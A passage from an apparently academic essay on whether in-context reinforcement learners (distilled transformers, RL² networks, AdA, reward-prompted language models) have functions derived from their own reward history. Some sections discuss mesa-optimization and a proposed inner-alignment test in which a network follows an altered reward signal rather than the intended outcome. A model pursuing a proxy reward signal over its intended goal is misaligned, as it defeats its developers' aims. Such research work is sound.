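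The distilled transformer improved with practice in all of these environments. In the grid environments it eventually matched a network trained directly on reward for a billion steps, and in Watermaze it came within 13% of such a network's performance.

The most informative comparison is with a transformer that had the same design and context length but was trained only on records from sources that had finished learning. It failed to improve in most settings. Laskin and colleagues explain that experts never need to search, so the network had no examples of what to do when the goal is unknown. The training records therefore have to show behaviour improving, since a long context and good behaviour to imitate were not enough here.

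The context also has to be long enough. Improvement first appeared when it held about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four. The number of training tasks mattered too. In Dark Key-to-Door, networks trained on 18 tasks or fewer learned nothing in context, those trained on 37 to 151 learned a little, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best.

In one experiment, Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on thinned records of the source's learning, and it learned new tasks much faster than the source did. The source had practised each of 2,048 Dark Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes, but the records kept only every tenth episode, so the source seemed to improve ten times as fast. The paper shows learning curves but gives no overall ratio for the speedup. A network that exactly matched the thinned records would need a tenth of the episodes. The source still reached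 slightly higher scores in the end, though it needed a separate set of weights for every task.

The transformer could learn this quickly without discovering a better way of learning, because the researchers had edited the records to show faster learning. The same applies when the source algorithm ran as 100 parallel copies that learned from one another's experience. Each copy's record shows the benefit of all 100, and the transformer imitates a single record.

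### Finding a hidden goal

Suppose the goal in a new Dark Room task is three cells to the right of the centre and two cells up. With an empty context, the transformer has no information about where the goal is. It gives each of the five possible actions some probability, and a program draws one at random. In the first episode, it wanders and reaches the goal by chance at step 14. Its context now contains the goal's coordinates next to a reward of 1. In the next episode, moves right and up become more probable. If the transformer takes the shortest route, it arrives on the fifth step and can collect 16 rewards by staying there.

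So the transformer has real alternatives and tries them. Reward also seems to explain its later moves. Two rooms with goals in different places give the same observations for the same moves, and differ only in when a reward arrives. A network that reliably finds the goal in either room must therefore be using the rewards in its context. Unlike the colour codes in a prompt, these rewards are effects of the network's own earlier moves. If it had never stepped on the goal, its context would contain no reward to guide it there.

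A disposition to go to the rewarded cell persists after the transformer first finds it. The transformer does not need to repeat the route that succeeded, and it replaces 14 steps of wandering with a five-step route it may never have taken before. Nor does the context favour rewarded moves, since it stores every move and drops the oldest first. This is still selection by consequences, but at a coarser grain than individual moves or routes. A rat that takes a short cut to its lever would be a similar case.

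The transformer may not need a general method of learning to do this. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, show that the loss is lowest when

P(a | x) = Σ P(M | x) × P_source(a | x, M),

where x is the context and the sum covers the possible tasks M. On their description, the network identifies the task and then acts as the source would in it. This has the same form as the Bayesian account of worked examples, and in Dark Room identifying the task is easy because one reward singles out one goal in 81. A rule for returning to rewarded cells would then do most of the work.

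The formula implies that the source knew more than it did. A learning algorithm must choose its actions from its own experience, so if x contains all of that experience, adding the task M changes nothing. The formula then reduces to doing what the source would do after x. Identifying the task helps when the context omits experience that shaped the source, as a short or thinned context does.

One of Laskin and colleagues' experiments rules out a very narrow kind of recognition. They used a bandit problem with ten options, or arms, and 100 pulls. In training, the odd-numbered arms were the better ones 95% of the time, and in the test the even-numbered arms were. The distilled transformer did nearly as well as its source, UCB, an algorithm that favours arms that have given high rewards or that it has rarely tried, so the transformer had evidently learned more than a preference for odd numbers.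 A simple rule might still explain the result, which would be compatible with the own-history reading. Similarly, if a rat's brain used a very simple rule to strengthen lever pressing, the saccharin would still explain why the rat presses.

### When there is a better move than the source's

Outer training and reward usually favour the same moves, because the source learned to get reward, but they favour different moves where the source did badly. Suppose a room has only one goal, and the source has already found it but is still exploring. In records like the current context, the source heads for the goal 60% of the time and wanders off 40% of the time. The transformer minimizes its loss by predicting exactly these proportions, for an average loss of 0.67 per step. If it headed for the goal 99% of the time, it would earn more reward, but its average loss on these records would be 1.85. Outer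 training therefore penalizes the transformer for wandering off less often than the source did, even though wandering off reduces its reward.

On the mechanism reading, each move has the derived function of matching what the source would do. Going back to the goal counts as success only because the source would have gone back. The rat differs because evolution favoured its learning mechanism for the effects of learned behaviour, such as getting food. The transformer's moves had no effects during its training, so a function derived from that training can only be to match the source. On the own-history reading, going to the goal has the function of getting reward, because earlier reward explains why the transformer now goes there.

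A defender of the mechanism reading could object that even the inner process's response to reward comes from outer training. If researchers ran the same method with a source that had learned to avoid reward, the loss would have exactly the same form, but the resulting transformer would stay away from any cell where it had received a 1. A 1 in the context therefore strengthens behaviour only because outer training gave it that role. This is true, but evolution gave sweetness the same role in rats, so the objection would count equally against the rat, where the case for a learned function is strong.

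A more serious rival explanation is that the transformer inherits its function. The source's habit of returning to the goal persisted because it brought reward. The transformer has a similar habit because the source had it. This seems to meet Millikan's test for copying, and on her theory copies can have the functions of their originals. Returning to the goal could then have the function of getting reward even if nothing in the context counts as selection. But this explanation covers only the source behaviour that reward had shaped, and the transformer imitates the source's aimless wandering just as faithfully.

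Butlin's account of agency does not settle the dispute. He concludes that a network trained to copy DQN is not an agent, which applies well to the expert-trained baseline. The distilled transformer, however, makes many unrewarded moves to reach a goal, and rewards from the new task directly affect its later moves. But Butlin also requires the process to have the function of promoting reward over an episode, and the two readings disagree about whether it does.

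In practice, a weak source tends to limit how well the distilled network performs. Ma and colleagues' source did poorly in Dark Key-to-Door, and they blame it for the fact that networks distilled from it earned less than rivals that had access to optimal actions or to the desired total reward. We would expect this of a process that reproduces another system's learning, so it gives the mechanism reading some support. It isn't decisive, since a rat can also fail to find the best way of getting saccharin, and we would not conclude that it was aiming at something else.

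### Records with no learner behind them

The transformer can inherit its function from a learner only if a learner produced its training data. In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) tested whether the data need to come from a learner. For the two grid environments, they wrote a program that was given the goal's location and walked to it. At each step, the program took a random action with probability ε and otherwise moved toward the goal. They gradually lowered ε from 1 to 0, so each record began with random wandering and ended with perfect behaviour. The records looked like records of learning, although the program that produced them never learned.

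Transformers trained on these records learned new tasks in context, including Dark Room goals absent from the training data (65 goals were used for training and 16 for testing). The method also worked in Watermaze, but there the researchers had to train the underlying policies with reinforcement learning before adding noise. The grid results are therefore stronger evidence that distillation does not require a real learner.

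Another difference is that Laskin and colleagues' source updated its weights in response to rewards, so a reward influenced what it did next. The noisy program would have walked to the goal even without rewards, so in its records rewards are only correlated with where later moves tend to lead. The transformer learned this correlation, and when it acted for itself, it returned to a cell because it had received a reward there. Selection by consequences can thus appear in the inner process without having occurred in the training data.

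This weakens the idea of an inherited function. The noisy program's behaviour did not persist because of reward, so the transformer has no reward-getting function to inherit, except perhaps one from the programmers' intentions. Yet in a new room this transformer behaves much as Laskin and colleagues' does. Anyone who thinks both networks have the function of getting reward has a reason to look for that function in the context.

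Because the program knew the goal, its moves were evidence of where the goal was. A transformer trained on the program's records could treat its own earlier moves as similar evidence, and keep heading left only because it had gone left before. It would then be persisting by matching earlier behavior, like the language models that continued another agent's trades. Good results on new goals suggest that reward usually outweighs this tendency, but they don't show that the tendency is absent.

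Zisman and colleagues also stopped lowering ε before it reached zero, so that even the best behaviour in the data was poor. The transformers did much better than the data:

| Environment | Best policy in the data | Distilled transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

Much of this gain may come from the rule for turning predictions into moves, which is a simpler explanation than an inner process that pursues reward beyond what outer training required. A perfect imitator that sampled its moves from the predicted probabilities would be as noisy as its data and score about 6.36 in Dark Room. Suppose ε is 0.5 and there are five actions. The program's preferred action then has a probability of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and each of the others has 0.1, so a system that always takes the most probable action removes the noise and walks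 straight to the goal. The loss covers only the predictions, and it would penalize a network for assigning the preferred action a probability of 1 instead of 0.6.

The method's success depended on how good the recorded policies were and how quickly they improved. When the best policy in the Dark Key-to-Door data earned 30% of the maximum reward, the transformer still improved on it. When the best policy earned 15%, the transformer learned to find the key but not the door, probably because the data contained too few examples of reaching the door. Records of 2,000 episodes per task worked best. In records of 200 episodes, the noise fell so fast that there was little exploration, and in records of 4,000 or 10,000, the improvement was so gradual that it barely showed within a limited context.

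### Longer tasks and longer memories

The original experiments used short episodes because the amount of computation in attention grows with the square of the context's length. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, replaced the transformer with Mamba, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. Mamba's computation grows only in proportion to the length. In tests on four simulated robots, it beat a transformer of similar size on all of them, though only narrowly on two.

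In the robot tasks, the need for a long record varies. A two-dimensional cheetah has to run at a target speed that it isn't given. Only the network whose context held the source's whole thinned history seemed to learn this. With shorter contexts, performance levelled off after an early guess. But when a robot arm had to push an object to an unknown place, networks with short contexts did well almost from the start. Rewards in the context can explain little of that success, because the network had received hardly any. High scores are therefore weaker evidence that a network learns from its own history than improvement over several episodes is.

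Robots also have continuous actions, so Beaussant and Mounsif minimized the squared difference between the predicted and recorded action. They note that this kind of imitation departs from the usual aim of maximizing reward. For example, if the source turned fully left (−1) in half of the matching records and fully right (+1) in the other half, the best prediction is the average, 0, which is straight ahead. A network that learned this might never reach a target on either side. Beaussant and Mounsif also chose the source carefully, because some fast-learning algorithms suffer sudden drops in performance and the network might imitate these too. Reproducing such a drop at the right moment would score well on the outer training objective.

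Ma and colleagues kept the transformer but added a second one that compresses older experience into a small, fixed number of memory tokens. When the recent context fills up, a trained gate controls how much of the old memory to replace. They tested this on a bandit problem with 50 pulls, an interruption in which actions are random and bring no reward, and then 50 more pulls of the same arms.

An ordinary distilled transformer with a short context lost its earlier experience during the interruption and had to explore again. Its learned preference lasts only as long as the rewards that support it remain in the context. In a rat, by contrast, reward changes the synapses, and the change can outlast any particular memory of being rewarded. The version with compressed memory kept its preference. After training with interruptions of 50 steps, it still matched UCB when the interruption lasted 100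 or 200 steps, whereas a transformer with a long context got substantially worse.

Compressed memory also resembles selection in a way that an ordinary context does not. The bandit experiment used only 15 memory tokens, so keeping one piece of information could mean losing another. This is at least close to Garson's requirement that rivals affect one another through a shared resource. But Ma and colleagues trained the compressor and the gate to help predict the source's actions. A memory is kept because memories of its kind helped with imitation during training, whether or not it has led to reward in the present task. The competition among memories therefore fits the mechanism reading better than the competition among actions does.

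### A proof that attention can improve a policy

None of these experiments reveals which procedure the distilled networks carry out. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, approached the problem from the other side and proved that a single block of linear attention can perform a known reinforcement learning update. One of their examples is SARSA, which estimates the value of an action as w·φ(s, a), where φ is a list of numbers describing situation s and action a, and w is a list of adjustable weights. These weights belong to the estimate and not to the transformer. After n steps, SARSA changes them to

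w′ = w + (α/n) Σ δᵢ φ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where α is a step size and δᵢ is the temporal difference error, the same measure of surprise that DQN uses, except that SARSA takes the value of the action actually chosen next and not of the best one available.

Suppose an action ends the episode and brings a reward of 1, its φ is 1, w starts at 0 and α is 0.2. The first error is 1, so w rises to 0.2. The next time, the error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so w rises to 0.36. If the action had brought no reward, w would have stayed at 0. The attention layer computes this sum much as it computes a regression step. Liang and Lai give a similar construction for actor-critic methods, which adjust a policy and a value estimate together.

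They also proved that training can find the right weights for the transformer if it starts close enough to them and the training tasks are varied enough. In their experiments, the trained layers recovered the predicted pattern after 5,000 randomly generated tasks. On 100 new tasks, the frozen layer's updates led to nearly the same returns as SARSA's, and the returns rose towards the best possible. The proof covers linear attention, and a single head of ordinary softmax attention did not match SARSA.

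Like von Oswald and colleagues' first construction, this result shows what a transformer can do and what one particular kind of training produces. It does not show that Laskin and colleagues' networks use SARSA. Their transformers turn a raw record into an action, whereas Liang and Lai's layer receives the current w and prepared descriptions of each step, and returns a new w. A separate program then uses this w to choose actions and collect the next stretch of experience.

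Still, the result answers one doubt about regression in the forward pass, which was that predictions had no effect on the examples. Here, each new w changes which actions the program takes, and so changes the rewards the layer receives next. The layer calculates w without trying out rival values, so any selection has to be among actions. The program mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value but sometimes takes a random one, and actions that turn out well become more frequent.

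The conflict with outer training remains, because Liang and Lai trained the layer to minimize the squared difference between its new w and SARSA's. On the test tasks, the layer's returns fell short of the best possible ones. SARSA's fell short by the same amount, because its simple value estimates cannot represent every task exactly. A layer that found a better w would earn more reward but have a higher loss.

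## Networks trained by reward to adapt within a trial

Outer training scores a distilled transformer on imitation, so the rewards in its context favour something that outer training did not. Training a network on reward from the start removes this difference. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) used this approach, now known as meta-reinforcement learning. The resulting networks adapt to reward within a context, as the rat and the distilled transformer do. But because outer training also favoured reward, it is harder to see what the history in the context could add.

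### How the training works

Both groups used a recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The input at each step includes the network's last action and the reward that followed. Duan and colleagues use "trial" to mean a series of episodes in the same task. The network keeps its hidden state between episodes, so what happened in the first episode can affect what it does in the second. At the start of a new trial, the hidden state resets and the network faces a new, randomly chosen task.

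Outer training adjusts the weights θ to maximize

J(θ) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over tasks and over chance events within them. The sum covers the whole trial, not just one episode. A move that earns nothing can therefore raise J if it reveals where the rewards are. The researchers wrote no rule for exploring. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly changes the weights over many trials, and any adaptation within a trial has to take place in the hidden state.

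Suppose a trained network with frozen weights faces a machine with two arms. The left arm pays 1 on 20% of pulls and the right arm on 80%, but the network's input does not include these rates. In training, each arm's rate could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. After s payouts in n pulls, the best estimate of an arm's rate is then (s + 1)/(n + 2), which starts at 0.5. A well-trained network behaves roughly as if it kept these estimates:

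| Pull | Arm | Payout | Estimate for left | Estimate for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Left | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Right | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Right | 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Right | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 5 | Right | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The failure on the fourth pull lowers the network's estimate for the right arm, but that estimate is still higher than the one for the left, so the network keeps pulling right. Over 100 pulls, the right arm gives about 80 rewards, and choosing at random gives about 50. If the arms' rates had been swapped, the network with the same weights would probably have come to prefer the left arm. So the rewards in this trial explain its current preference, just as saccharin explains why the rat presses its lever.

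### What the networks learn to do

Duan and colleagues tested their network on bandit problems with 5 to 50 arms and 10 to 500 pulls. Among other strategies, they compared it with always choosing the arm with the highest Gittins index, which combines an arm's expected payout with the value of learning more about it. This strategy is optimal when play continues forever and later rewards count for less. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network earned 83.5 on average, the Gittins strategy 82.8 and random choice 49.9. In the hardest setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins strategy 463.7.

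They then trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins strategy, and it performed as well as the strategy. This suggests that the outer reinforcement learning algorithm limited performance in the hardest setting. The two networks make similar choices in response to similar payouts, although outer training scored one on reward and the other on imitation. Their pulls have different functions on the mechanism reading, but on the own-history reading both networks can have the function of getting payouts.

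In another experiment, the network had to find a target in a small maze from first-person images. Each training trial consisted of two episodes in the same maze. The network's average successful route fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second. When the researchers ran it for three more episodes, its routes averaged 42.6, 43.5 and 43.9 steps, so it did not keep improving past the trial length it had trained on. Occasionally it seemed not to retain the target's location and searched again.

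Wang and colleagues showed that what a network learns within a trial depends on the family of tasks it was trained on. In some of their two-armed bandits, the arms' reward probabilities always added up to 1, so a failure on one arm was evidence in favour of the other. Networks trained on these bandits exploited this, but did worse on bandits with independent arms. For example, if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.9, a network that expects them to add up to 1 may find that the first arm usually gives a reward, conclude that the second usually doesn't, and never try it.

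They also adapted an experiment in which the psychologist Harry Harlow let monkeys choose between two objects, one of which always hid food. The network chose between two photographs by turning its view towards one of them. Throughout a trial, one photograph brought a reward of 1 and the other −1, while their positions changed at random. With photographs it had never seen in training, a successful network chose the rewarded one from the second choice onwards, whichever it had chosen first. Only 43% of training runs reached this level, even with the better of two designs.

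### Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) applied the same idea on a much larger scale. Its Adaptive Agent, or AdA, acts in simulated three-dimensional worlds and sees them as first-person images. Each task has a goal, such as bringing two objects together, and often hidden rules. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they touch and leave a purple cube behind. To reach its goal, AdA may have to discover which objects to combine and avoid combinations that destroy something it needs.

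The single-player version of AdA had 353 million weights, 169 million of them in the transformer that served as its memory. It trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, with an automatic curriculum that favoured tasks at the edge of its abilities. Each attempt at a task lasted 10 to 40 seconds. AdA got up to six attempts per task in training, and it carried its memory from one attempt to the next.

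With its weights frozen, AdA improved over repeated attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks, in tests with up to 13 attempts. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its median score rose about as steeply with practice as that of human players. This comparison is rough because the human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA also failed on a few tasks that people could solve. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in the training worlds.

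The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the field's development up to AdA, which remains a landmark. It is less clear which system of this kind leads in 2026. A related line of work automates the design of learning algorithms. According to Lehman (2025), Oh and colleagues reported in *Nature* an algorithm that can create a state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithm. This is not necessarily in-context adaptation, because a machine-designed algorithm may still work by changing a network's weights.

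### A new learning algorithm, or conditioning on observations

In 2020 these results set off a dispute on the online forum LessWrong, starting with Adam Scholl's post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*. The post discussed an interview with Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, who said his group had trained a recurrent network with one learning algorithm and found that a second emerged "out of thin air". The group thought this would happen whenever a system has memory, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains its weights, and its tasks resemble one another. Scholl considered the result a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization and tentative evidence that training tends strongly to produce it.

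Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result follows from basic theory. A network that cannot observe which arm is better has to base its choices on past payouts, and reinforcement learning tends to find policies that do well. He argued that we should therefore expect a trained network to adapt, and that we learn little from seeing it do so. Shah accepted one summary of his position, that the network is merely "conditioning on observations", but he also thought it reasonable to say that training had produced a separate learning algorithm. He rejected treating the result as evidence that the network searches through options internally. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, agreed that it was not really evidence about internal structure.

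So the two sides disagreed less about what the network does than about how surprising that behavior is and what it implies. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines their descriptions, saying that a fully trained RL² network implements a free-standing learning algorithm that mimics the Bayes-optimal policy. That policy earns the highest expected reward given the range of possible tasks and the evidence so far, which makes it an especially clear case of conditioning on observations.

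A commenter on Scholl's post suggested that the network might follow a much simpler rule, such as usually repeating whichever action recently brought the most reward. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) provide evidence against this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks for which they could calculate the best policy. The trained networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from that policy. Networks that started training from different random weights also converged on the same behaviour.

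Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states. For arms that either give a reward or don't, a Bayes-optimal agent needs to store only the number of successes and failures on each. The researchers trained a small network to translate the recurrent network's states into the Bayes-optimal agent's states, and the translated states led to nearly the same outputs. Translation in the other direction worked less well, probably because the recurrent network stores more than it needs. For example, a Bayes-optimal predictor of coin flips is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, but the recurrent network may be in two different states.

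The similarity of states is weak evidence by itself, because even untrained networks often scored well on it in the bandit tasks. A random recurrent network tends to give each history its own state, from which a translator can recover the counts. The match in outputs after training is stronger evidence that these networks do something close to Bayesian updating, at least in 20-step problems with known solutions. Mikulik and colleagues do not claim that networks trained on harder tasks reach the best policy.

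The comparison supports part of each side's position. The network has an organized procedure for learning from payouts, and that procedure conditions on observations. But a Bayes-optimal agent doesn't need to search when it acts, because it could look up the right arm in a table of counts. So the comparison gives little support to Scholl's claim about mesa-optimization. The own-history reading doesn't depend on that claim, because selection by consequences doesn't require the network to represent an objective or search for ways to achieve it.

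### Whether the trial adds a target or only finds the means

In the two-armed bandit, both readings count a payout as success. On the own-history reading, pulling the right arm has the function of getting payouts because earlier payouts sustained it. On the mechanism reading, this is a derived function, which it has because outer training favoured networks whose choices brought payouts. A choice could have the same function from both sources, so the own-history reading could be true here without changing what the network aims at.

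The mechanism reading can also explain behaviour that we would not expect the trial's own rewards to select. Wang and colleagues trained a network on slot machines with eleven arms, allowing five pulls per trial. One of the first ten arms, the target, gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the target, with 0.2 indicating the second arm, 0.3 the third, and so on. On the first pull, the eleventh arm gave 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the others gave (9 × 1 + 5)/10 = 1.4. The trained network still pulled the eleventh arm first and then the target arm for the remaining four pulls, for an average total of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55.

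When the network first pulls the target arm in a trial, no earlier payout from that arm can have sustained the choice. The payout of 0.2 was a clue that the network could use only because outer training had taught it the code. The network's first pull, of the eleventh arm, also came before any reward in the trial. Like the octopus synapse that survived before it had ever caused a retreat, these choices lack the history of effects that a direct function requires. The own-history reading can begin to apply once the target arm has paid 5, but by then the network has already settled on that arm.

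A two-stage task gives a less clear case. The network first chooses between two actions. Each usually leads to a different place, but a quarter of the time it leads to the other's usual place. One place gives a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%, and which place is better changes from trial to trial. If the first action leads to its unusual place and the network receives a reward there, the second action is now the better way back. Wang and colleagues' network tended to switch to the second action, so the reward made the action that preceded it less likely. They caution that this pattern doesn't prove that the network plans ahead. A defender of the own-history reading could reply that the reward selected going to that place, not the action that happened to lead there. Selection would then act on destinations rather than single actions, as when a distilled transformer returns to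 a rewarded cell by a new route.

The eleven-armed machine also bears on whether these networks have goals. Butlin excludes ordinary bandit systems from agency because their choices do not affect what they face next. But this network receives its payouts as input, so when it pulls the eleventh arm, it gives up reward for an input it can use later. Since outer training favoured reward over the whole trial, the network plausibly meets Butlin's condition of sensitivity to instrumental value. It can therefore have a goal, but it was outer training that made its choices sensitive to later reward.

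Changes to outer training can also alter how a network treats the same rewards. Bayes-optimal agents are indifferent to risk, so they value an arm that always gives 0.5 the same as one that gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports that modified meta-training produced agents that are sensitive to risk. If one such agent prefers the steady arm, the rewards in its context identify which arm is steady but don't explain why the agent prefers steadiness.

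AdA's input includes its goal. If the goal is to bring two objects together, AdA does not have to learn from rewards that this counts as success. It learns from failed attempts which combinations don't work, and in later attempts it carries out the successful method faster. In this case it is natural to say that AdA uses the history within the trial to find the means to a goal that something else has set.

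### Reversing the reward input

Saccharin could distinguish the two readings in the rat's case because it is sweet but provides no energy. An equivalent test for a network would change the reward number in its input but leave the original source of reward alone. Hubinger (2019) proposed such a test in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. Researchers would train an agent with its last reward as an input, alter that input after training, and measure whether the agent kept pursuing the original reward or switched to the altered one. He suggested comparing this agent with one that receives no reward input. If the original goal is built into the agent's weights, the agent should at least not succeed at the new one. If the agent instead pursues the reward given in its input, it should succeed at the new reward and fail at the old one.

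Suppose the left arm still pays on 20% of pulls and the right arm on 80%, but the network now receives a 0 for every payout and a 1 for every failure. Left then looks to the network like the arm that pays 80% of the time, so the network will probably settle on left and collect few actual payouts. These pulls may succeed on the own-history reading, because the 1s in the input sustained them, but they fail on the mechanism reading if outer training favoured actual payouts. Both readings predict the same choices, because the network has no other information about payouts. The choices don't show that the network has acquired a new goal, just as a thermostat's errors with a faulty thermometer don't show that it has acquired a new target.

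A better test would give the network rewards that conflict with another source of information about what to pursue. In the maze, reaching a red block always brought a reward in training, so researchers could make the reward input negative at the red block and positive somewhere else. With AdA, they could reward an outcome that contradicts the goal in its input. A network that kept going to the red block despite repeated negative inputs would count against the own-history reading, because the rewards in its context would not explain its behavior.

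A published result for the full test is hard to find, and Hubinger's post is a proposal without results. Wang and colleagues removed the reward input in several tasks, and performance fell to chance. This shows that the networks needed the input to adapt, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a misleading one. It is also unclear from their description whether they removed the input during training or only afterwards.

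The closest result is a simulation that Scholl describes in a footnote to his post. In the original experiment, researchers stimulated or blocked dopamine activity while animals pressed a lever, which raised or lowered the animals' preference for that lever regardless of whether it gave food. Wang and colleagues simulated this in 2018 with a meta-trained network, again with fixed weights, and found a similar pattern. This suggests that such a network can follow an altered signal instead of the outcome that normally produces it. Scholl doesn't say in his brief summary whether the network had any independent evidence about the food, so the simulation may be closer to the reversed bandit than to the altered maze.

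If a network did abandon the red block and go wherever the input was positive, the mechanism reading could still explain it. Reaching the block and receiving a high number went together in every training trial, so outer training favoured both and doesn't determine which was the target. This is the same problem of grain as with Dretske's bacteria. A defender of the mechanism reading could say that the target was the high number all along. A defender of the own-history reading could answer that only the new trial separated the two, and that the network's behaviour then persisted because of the number and not the block. On that view, the history in the context would decide between two candidate targets that outer training had not distinguished.

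## Language models given numerical rewards in the prompt

Networks trained by meta-reinforcement learning receive reward as an input throughout their training, so we should expect them to use it. Developers train large language models mostly to predict text and follow instructions, and a score after an answer is just more text. Even so, several groups have found that a model's answers improve when its prompt contains its earlier answers and their scores. The model then looks rather like the rat at its lever, but in some of these studies a program outside the model does the selecting.

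### Scores after each attempt

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested a loop in which a language model attempts a task and a reward function gives the attempt a numerical score. The next prompt contains the task and as many earlier attempts as fit, each with its score after the word "Reward". It also contains an instruction either to give an answer completely different from every earlier one (exploration) or to use the earlier attempts to get higher rewards (exploitation). In the preset version the two instructions alternate, and in the autonomous version the model picks one.

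One task was the Game of 24, in which the model has to make 24 from four numbers, using each once. GPT-4.1 played the game, and a separate call to GPT-4.1 scored each step from 0 to 3 based on how likely the attempt still was to reach 24. In one of the paper's example prompts, the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. An attempt starts with 9 + 10 = 19, which scores 3, and continues with 19 − 13 = 6, which also scores 3. It then adds the remaining 4 and 6 to get 10, which scores 0. The scores show that the mistake was in the last step, where multiplying would have given 24.

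Song and colleagues also tested their method on ScienceWorld, this time with GPT-4.1 mini. ScienceWorld is a text-based simulation with 30 tasks, such as changing the state of water, and gives up to 100 points for completing subgoals. The researchers compared their method with three others. Best-of-N makes many independent attempts and keeps the best. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own answer in words and revises it. In Reflexion, it writes reflections on earlier attempts and uses them in the next one.

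| Method | Game of 24 (% solved) | ScienceWorld (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 49 | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44 | 74 |
| Self-Refine | 47 | 83 |
| Rewards in the prompt, preset | 90 | 88 |
| Rewards in the prompt, autonomous | 84 | 87 |

These figures use the best attempt so far on each problem, so 90% means that at least one of 50 attempts was right on 90% of the problems, not that the fiftieth was. Best-of-N had the same advantage, because the researchers used the true answers to pick its best attempt.

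In a third task, GPT-4.1 wrote short four-paragraph passages in which each paragraph had to end with a different one of four unrelated sentences, and it received a coherence rating from 1 to 10 as its reward. A separate automatic judge chose the reward method's passages over Reflexion's 59% of the time and over best-of-N's 94% of the time.

The method also helped four open-source configurations with writing and competition mathematics. In Song and colleagues' table, it beat the best rival method in seven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, tied in three and lost in two. These results are more mixed than their description of the method as consistently better than Self-Refine and Reflexion.

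### Changing the rewards

An instruction to try something completely different should by itself raise the chance that one of 50 attempts is right. Song and colleagues therefore tested the exploration instruction with no rewards in the prompt, and the best attempts were significantly worse. Using only the exploitation instruction, with rewards, was among the best conditions. Performance dropped when they set every reward to 0 or kept only the three latest attempts. They also tried keeping the rewards and removing the instruction, but they don't discuss that result separately.

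The zero condition is hard to interpret because a list of zeros is evidence that every attempt failed. A model that treated the zeros as real scores would move away from its good attempts as well as its bad ones. Shuffling the real scores among the attempts would have been a cleaner test.

Another experiment gives better evidence that scores explain later answers. GPT-4.1 mini wrote abstracts for 30 papers from their titles alone, all of which appeared after its training data ended. The reward was ROUGE recall, roughly the share of the real abstract's wording that the generated one contains. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, Self-Refine 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46. With rewards in its prompt, the model reached 0.59 over 200 attempts. It could not have memorised these abstracts, so the improvement must have come from trying out wordings and following the scores.

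Song and colleagues also looked for signs of the rewards inside Qwen3-32B. They took five attempts at each of 100 writing problems and randomly labelled each attempt with a reward of 1 or 10. Attention to an attempt correlated significantly with its label in 597 of 2,048 attention heads, or about 29%, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Of these heads, 249 attended more to attempts with high labels and 348 more to those with low labels. Because the labels were random, the heads were responding to the number rather than the quality of the writing. This shows that the model processes the numbers, but not that it prefers high ones.

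These experiments support the own-history reading fairly well on the questions that separate it from the other reading. The model produces different attempts, the rewards are effects of those attempts, and the rewards help explain what it does next. But in the main experiments the prompt also told the model to seek higher rewards. Its pursuit of reward may come from that instruction and from its training to follow instructions, as the trading agents' goal of maximizing profit does. In that case, the scores would only provide information about how to carry out the instruction. The condition without the instruction therefore matters most here, and a full analysis of it would be more useful than another benchmark.

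### Scores from the same model

In the Game of 24 and the writing task, the same model produced and scored the answers, without external feedback. Song and colleagues argue that such scores still help because judging an answer is easier than producing one. For example, it is easy to see that 4 and 6 can make 24, but harder to find a way of reaching 4 and 6 from the original numbers. Scoring in a separate call gives the model the result of a computation it had not done while answering. The researchers expect the maximum improvement from such scores to be smaller than from external ones.

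Self-Refine also relies on the model's own judgement, but expresses it in words instead of numbers. At first, its coherence ratings on the writing task matched those of the reward method. When both methods ran for another 50 attempts, Self-Refine levelled off and then declined, while the reward method kept improving. The researchers attribute the decline to Self-Refine's growing context, so this comparison doesn't show that numbers are better than words in general.

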